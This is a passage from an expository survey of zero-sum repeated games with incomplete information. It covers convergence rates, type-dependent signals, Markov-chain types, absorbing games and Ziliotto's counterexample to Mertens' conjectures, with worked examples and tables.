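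1. If player 2 plays this column with probability δ, it costs about δ per stage.
2. If player 1 gains g per stage by using the type, player 2's belief moves only when the informative column comes up. The expected squared movement per stage is therefore of order δg².
3. The total squared movement over n stages is bounded, so g is at most of order 1/√(nδ).
4. Player 2 wants to make δ + 1/√(nδ) small, and the best δ is of order n^(−1/3). Both terms then have that order.

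Reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many stages with full monitoring and a thousand times as many with signals. Renault credits Zamir with showing that no better general rate exists, whether one player or both have private information. Mertens showed in 1998 that the worst-case error is of order (ln n / n)^(1/3) when only player 1 is informed and the signals depend on the type.

### Signals that depend on the types

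The treatise chapter *Incomplete Information on Two Sides* notes that no general results are available when both players are informed and the signals depend on the types. Renault's 2018 survey also lists as an open problem whether the limit value exists under general signals.

Game theorists have solved some special cases, including the "no signals" games studied by Mertens, Zamir, Sorin and Christian Waternaux. In these games, chance picks one of several matrices and tells neither player which. Neither player sees the other's actions. After every stage, a public announcement either names the true matrix or is blank, depending on the matrix and the actions. The limit of v_n always exists, but the maxmin and the minmax of the endless game may differ, even though neither player starts with private information.

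Once the matrix is announced, both players know it, and the rest of the game is worth the value of that matrix. The announcement therefore has the same effect as ending the game with a fixed payoff. A simpler game with no unknown matrix, a version of the *Big Match* in which player 1 can stop the game, shows why this can make the maxmin and minmax differ if players do not see each other's actions.

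| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 at this and every later stage | 0 at this and every later stage |
| Continue | 0 at this stage | 1 at this stage |

Suppose player 1 does not see which columns player 2 plays. In a game of n stages, player 1 can choose the stopping stage uniformly at random. If player 2 plays Left at stage t, the chance that player 1 stops there contributes (n − t + 1)/n² to the expected average payoff. If player 2 plays Right at stage t, the chance that player 1 is still waiting contributes (n − t)/n². These contributions sum to at least (n − 1)/(2n), which tends to 1/2 as n grows. Player 2 can hold the average to 1/2 by playing Left or Right with equal probability at every stage, so the limit value is 1/2.

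In the infinite game, player 1's strategy consists of a probability of stopping at each stage and a probability of never stopping. A player 2 who knows these probabilities can play Right until the probability of a later stop is below ε, then Left. If player 1 stops while player 2 is playing Right, the payoff is 0 forever. Otherwise, once player 2 switches to Left, the payoff is 0 at every stage until player 1 stops, which happens with probability below ε. The maxmin is therefore 0, while the minmax is 1/2.

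*On values of repeated games with signals* (2014) gives these two numbers for the version in which only player 2 sees past actions. It also proves that the endless game has a value when signals are symmetric, meaning that both players always have the same information. This holds for every payoff that is a measurable function of the whole infinite play, such as the upper limit of the averages.

### Knowing the game but not the opponent's belief

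A player can know the payoffs and still be uncertain about what the other player believes. Sorin and Zamir studied this case in 1985 and called it lack of information on "one and a half" sides. In their model, chance first picks one of two priors and tells only player 2 which one. It then draws k from that prior and tells only player 1. The payoffs depend on k alone. Renault reports that their example has no uniform value.

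The game with the M-shaped graph shows how this can happen. Types a and b are equally likely, and player 2 receives a private hint that correctly identifies the type with probability 3/4. We compare three versions of the game.

- Without any hint, player 1 draws a row by the 3/4–1/4 lottery and plays it forever, which yields 1 per stage.
- If the hint is public, player 2's belief in type a starts at 3/4 or 1/4. Player 1 ignores the type, and the payoff is again 1.
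- If the hint is private, player 1 doesn't know which of these two beliefs player 2 holds.

In the third version the 3/4–1/4 lottery yields only 1/4. Suppose it selects Top. If the hint was b, the two pieces of evidence cancel and player 2 again considers both types equally likely, so player 2 plays Right and loses 0 on average. If the hint was a, which happens with probability 5/8, player 2 assigns probability 9/10 to type a and plays Middle, losing 4 × 1/10 = 0.4 on average. Player 2's overall average loss is therefore 5/8 × 0.4 = 1/4.

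Player 1 does better by disclosing more. Let r be the probability that the lottery selects the row matching the type, Top for a and Bottom for b. For r of at least 3/4, the expected payoff is the smaller of r − 1/2 and 4(1 − r), and the best choice is r = 9/10. After Top, player 2's belief in type a is 27/28 or 3/4, depending on the hint. Middle is an optimal column at both beliefs, so the hint no longer helps player 2. Middle gives player 1 a payoff of 4 when the type is b, which has probability 1/10, so player 1 secures 0.4 per stage.

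The formulas for correlated types confirm that the maxmin is 0.4. The minmax is 1, which player 2 can guarantee by ignoring the hint. Player 2 cannot guarantee less because player 1, knowing player 2's strategy, can wait until it has revealed nearly all it ever will about the hint and then choose a lottery that fits the new beliefs. If the payoffs depended only on k and the hint were uninformative, the types would be independent and the game would have a uniform value, so the gap between 0.4 and 1 is due entirely to the correlation between the hint and the type.

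### Types that change over time

Now suppose that each player's type changes randomly from stage to stage according to a *Markov chain*, so the probabilities of the next type depend only on the current one. Each player sees only their own type, and the two chains run independently of each other and of the actions. *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides*, by Gensbittel and Renault, proves that v_n converges in every such game with finitely many types and actions.

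The outcome depends on how long a disclosed type remains informative. If a type has two possible values and keeps its current value with probability 0.9 at each stage, a player who learns it for certain gives that value probability 0.9 at the next stage, 0.82 at the one after, and about 0.506 after 20 stages. The probability approaches 0.5, so in the long run the disclosure is no longer informative.

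If both chains forget their past in this way, the infinite game has a uniform value even though both players have private information. Player 1 first ignores their own type until both players' beliefs are close to the long-run frequencies of the types. Player 1 then plays an optimal strategy of a long finite game that starts from these frequencies, and repeats the whole cycle forever. The waiting periods take up a negligible share of the time if the finite game is long enough. Player 2 can do the same. Repeating blocks failed for fixed types because a player who uses private information in one block cannot hide it in the next, but here the type can change during the wait, so what the opponent learned about it goes out of date.

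In other chains, part of the information is permanent. Gensbittel and Renault give the example of three types a, b and c, in which a and b turn into each other with probability 1/3 per stage and c never changes. The type never leaves the group it starts in, either {a, b} or {c}, but information about whether it is currently a or b soon goes out of date. Probabilists call these groups *recurrence classes*.

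For recurrent and aperiodic chains, in which every type keeps coming back at irregular times, the limit solves the Mertens–Zamir equations with u replaced by a function û. This function is the limit, as the game gets longer, of the value of a game in which neither player may reveal anything about the recurrence class of their type, though they may still use and reveal the type's position within the class. If a type alternates between a and b, knowing the starting type is permanent information. One can then treat every pair of stages as a single stage, so that the type no longer changes.

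The proof uses the replies that established the lower and upper bounds for fixed types, with long blocks in place of single stages. The hardest step is to show that the values of the restricted games converge uniformly, which Gensbittel and Renault do by proving that each value changes by at most three times the change in beliefs. They leave open whether the maxmin of the endless game is Cav_p Vex_q û, whether the discounted values have the same limit, and what happens if the two chains are correlated.

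### How hard the new u is to find

For fixed types, u is the value of a single matrix. Finding û means solving an entire dynamic game, even when only one player is informed. In an example Renault gave in 2006, the payoff is 1 at Top-Left in state a and 1 at Bottom-Right in state b. Player 1 sees the state, which stays the same from one stage to the next with probability α, and player 2 sees only the actions. Both states have long-run probability 1/2, so the limit value is a single number for each α below 1.

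A natural strategy for player 1 is to take as much as possible at each stage. Let w ≥ 1/2 be the probability that player 2 gives to the likelier state. In the less likely state, player 1 always plays the row that can pay in that state. In the likelier state, player 1 plays with probability (1 − w)/w the row that can pay there, and otherwise plays as in the less likely state. Player 1 then receives 1 with probability 1 − w, whichever column player 2 chooses.

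The more likely state's own row also reveals the state, and player 1 plays it with total probability 1 − w. The stage payoff therefore equals the probability that the state becomes known at that stage. In a long game, the average payoff is the frequency of these revelations, which is 1 divided by the average time between consecutive revelations.

Let w_1, w_2, … be the values of w at the stages after a revelation, as long as no new one occurs. Then w_1 = α, and by Bayes' rule each later value is the larger of c and 1 − c, where

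c = 3α − 1 − (2α − 1)/w_n.

The chance that no new revelation occurs in the first m stages is the product w_1 w_2 ⋯ w_m, so this strategy earns V per stage, where

1/V = 1 + w_1 + w_1 w_2 + w_1 w_2 w_3 + …

For α between 1/2 and 2/3, the sum gives V = α/(4α − 1). Renault reports that V is the limit value for α up to about 0.719, so the stage-by-stage strategy is optimal for these chains. He credits the case α = 2/3 to Alexandre Marino, the other values up to 2/3 to Johannes Hörner and colleagues, and the values from 2/3 to about 0.719 to Xavier Bressaud and Anthony Quas.

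| Probability α that the state stays the same | Limit value |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 2/3 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | about 0.380 |
| 0.9 | unknown in Renault's 2018 survey |
| 1 | 0.25 |

At α = 0.9 the stage-by-stage strategy is no longer good. The average time between revelations is slightly more than four stages, so the strategy earns just under 1/4, which is less than the 1/4 player 1 can get by ignoring the state and tossing a coin. Player 1 needs to mix using the state with hiding it, and the right mixture depends on how quickly player 2's belief drifts back towards 1/2.

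More is known about how the discounted values approach the limit. Shaiderman (2025), in *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value*, studies chains with one informed player. If the chain starts from its long-run distribution, the discounted value never rises as the players become more patient. If the chain is also *ergodic*, meaning that the effect of its starting state fades over time, the gap between v_λ and its limit shrinks faster than λ^x for every x below 1. The general bound for fixed types is only of order √λ.

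Shaiderman's proof of the first result adds an adversary who can erase player 2's memory. After an erasure, player 2's belief returns to the long-run distribution, so the game starts afresh. If erasures happen with a fixed probability at each stage, the number of stages between two erasures is random, and the expected payoff over those stages is a discounted payoff. The adversary can make erasures more frequent but not less frequent, so a less patient player 1 does at least as well. Shaiderman leaves the case of two informed players open.

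### Actions that end the game

In a stochastic game the players' actions can change the state. The simplest kind is an *absorbing game*, in which every state but one is permanent. *Irreversible Games with Incomplete Information* (Laraki, 2010) compares two examples by Sorin with the basic repeated game. All three have the payoffs of the previous example, 1 at Top-Left on type a and 1 at Bottom-Right on type b. The type is now fixed, and only player 1 knows it. The games differ in which actions freeze the current stage's payoff for the rest of the game.

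| Action that freezes the payoff | Limit value | At p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | p(1 − p) | 0.25 |
| Left, chosen by the uninformed player | p(1 − p) | 0.25 |
| Top, chosen by the informed player | (1 − p)(1 − e^{−p/(1 − p)}) | about 0.316 |

The non-revealing value is p(1 − p) in all three games. In repeated games with fixed types, the limit depends on the payoffs only through u, but this fails when an action can end the game.

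We can derive player 1's guarantee in the last row directly. Let time run from 0 to 1, and let type b always play Bottom. Type a plays Bottom at first and switches to Top at a random time t with density

(1 − p) / (p(1 − t)).

If player 2 plays Left around time t, type a's switch freezes a payoff of 1 for the remaining time 1 − t. This earns player 1 p × (1 − p)/(p(1 − t)) × (1 − t) = 1 − p per unit of time. If player 2 plays Right, type b earns 1 at Bottom-Right, which is also 1 − p per unit of time. Player 2 therefore loses 1 − p per unit of time with either column until type a is certain to have switched. That happens at T = 1 − e^{−p/(1 − p)}, when the switching density has integrated to 1. After T, player 2 plays Left and loses nothing more. Player 1's total is (1 − p)T, the formula in the table. At p = 1/2, type a switches within the first 63 per cent of the game.

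This strategy depends on knowing how long the game lasts. *Mertens conjectures in absorbing games with incomplete information*, by Bruno Ziliotto, proves that in every absorbing game where only player 1 has private information, for any given distance, player 1 also has a single strategy that comes within that distance of the limit value in all sufficiently long games. For absorbing games with two informed players and independent types, Ziliotto proves that v_n and v_λ converge to the same limit, using the approximation on a grid of beliefs described earlier. Laraki had extended the Mertens–Zamir equations to such games, but Ziliotto describes Laraki's proof for two informed players as incomplete.

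When a game can keep moving between many states, it matters which player controls the transitions. Dinah Rosenberg, Eilon Solan and Nicolas Vieille showed in 2004 that a stochastic game with one informed player has a uniform value if that player alone controls the state, and gave a counterexample where the uninformed player controls it. Renault (2008), in *The value of Repeated Games with an informed controller*, extends the positive result to games with signals, provided that player 1 can deduce the state and player 2's signal, and that player 2's actions do not affect the next state or player 2's own signal. Player 2 then cannot influence what he or she learns, and the long game reduces to an optimisation problem for player 1 alone, with player 2's belief as the variable.

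### Mertens' two conjectures

By the 1980s, researchers had found a limit value in every class of games they had solved. At the 1986 International Congress of Mathematicians in Berkeley, Mertens proposed two conjectures about zero-sum repeated games with finitely many states, actions and signals. In these games, the state may change in any way, and the players may receive any signals about it.

1. The values v_n and v_λ always converge to the same limit.
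2. If player 1 is better informed than player 2, in the sense that player 1 observes everything player 2 observes, then player 1 can guarantee this limit in the endless game.

Games with two informed players and fixed types satisfy the first conjecture. The gap between the maxmin and the limit value in these games does not contradict the second conjecture, because neither player is better informed than the other.

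Ziliotto (2016), in *Zero-sum repeated games*, disproved both conjectures with one example. It has seven states, and each player has two actions, Continue and Quit. Both players see all actions and payoffs and the same public signal, so they always share the same belief about the state. Player 2 controls a group of states with payoff 1, and player 1 controls a group with payoff 0. The other two states are permanent, one with payoff 1 and one with payoff 0. Each player wants to leave the group he or she controls because its payoff is the worst possible for that player.

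Playing Quit either moves the game to the other group of states or traps it in a permanent state. The risk of being trapped depends on the current state within the group, which the players don't know. Each time a player plays Continue, they receive one of two signals, D or D′, and a long run of D lowers the risk of quitting. Longer runs take more time to appear, so the controlling player has to weigh the delay against the risk.

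Ziliotto shows that for each λ the discounted game reduces to one in which each player picks the length of the run to wait for. Player 1 may pick any whole number, but player 2 may pick only even ones. The ideal run grows longer as the players become more patient, and player 2's ideal length is close to an even number for some discount rates but not for others. Player 2's disadvantage therefore keeps appearing and disappearing as λ falls to 0, and v_λ oscillates without converging. The value of Laraki and Renault's trapping game fails to converge for a similar reason, because one player can choose only among widely spaced levels of risk.

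Because both players have the same information, player 1 counts as better informed, so the example refutes the second conjecture as well. In a variant, neither v_n nor v_λ converges. Ziliotto also adapts the construction to games in which neither player receives signals about the state, and to games in which one player sees the state and the other receives no signals about it. In the original example, the theorem on symmetric signals still gives the endless game a value if the payoff is, for example, the upper limit of the averages, but that game is no longer connected to games with patient players.

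Ziliotto reports an informal idea among researchers that the conjectures hold when something about the game cannot be undone. With fixed types, a disclosure is permanent, and in an absorbing game the players cannot leave the final state. In Ziliotto's counterexample, a belief can return to an earlier value, and a player can try repeatedly. Ordinary stochastic games satisfy both conjectures even though their states can recur, but in those games both players always see the state. Ziliotto proposes a narrower conjecture that allows for both cases, in which Mertens' two statements should hold for games whose state has two parts. Both players always see the first part, which may change freely. The second part may be hidden, but it never returns to a value it has left.

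Fixed types never change, so this conjecture covers all games with two informed players and type-dependent signals. If it is true, v_n converges in all of them.
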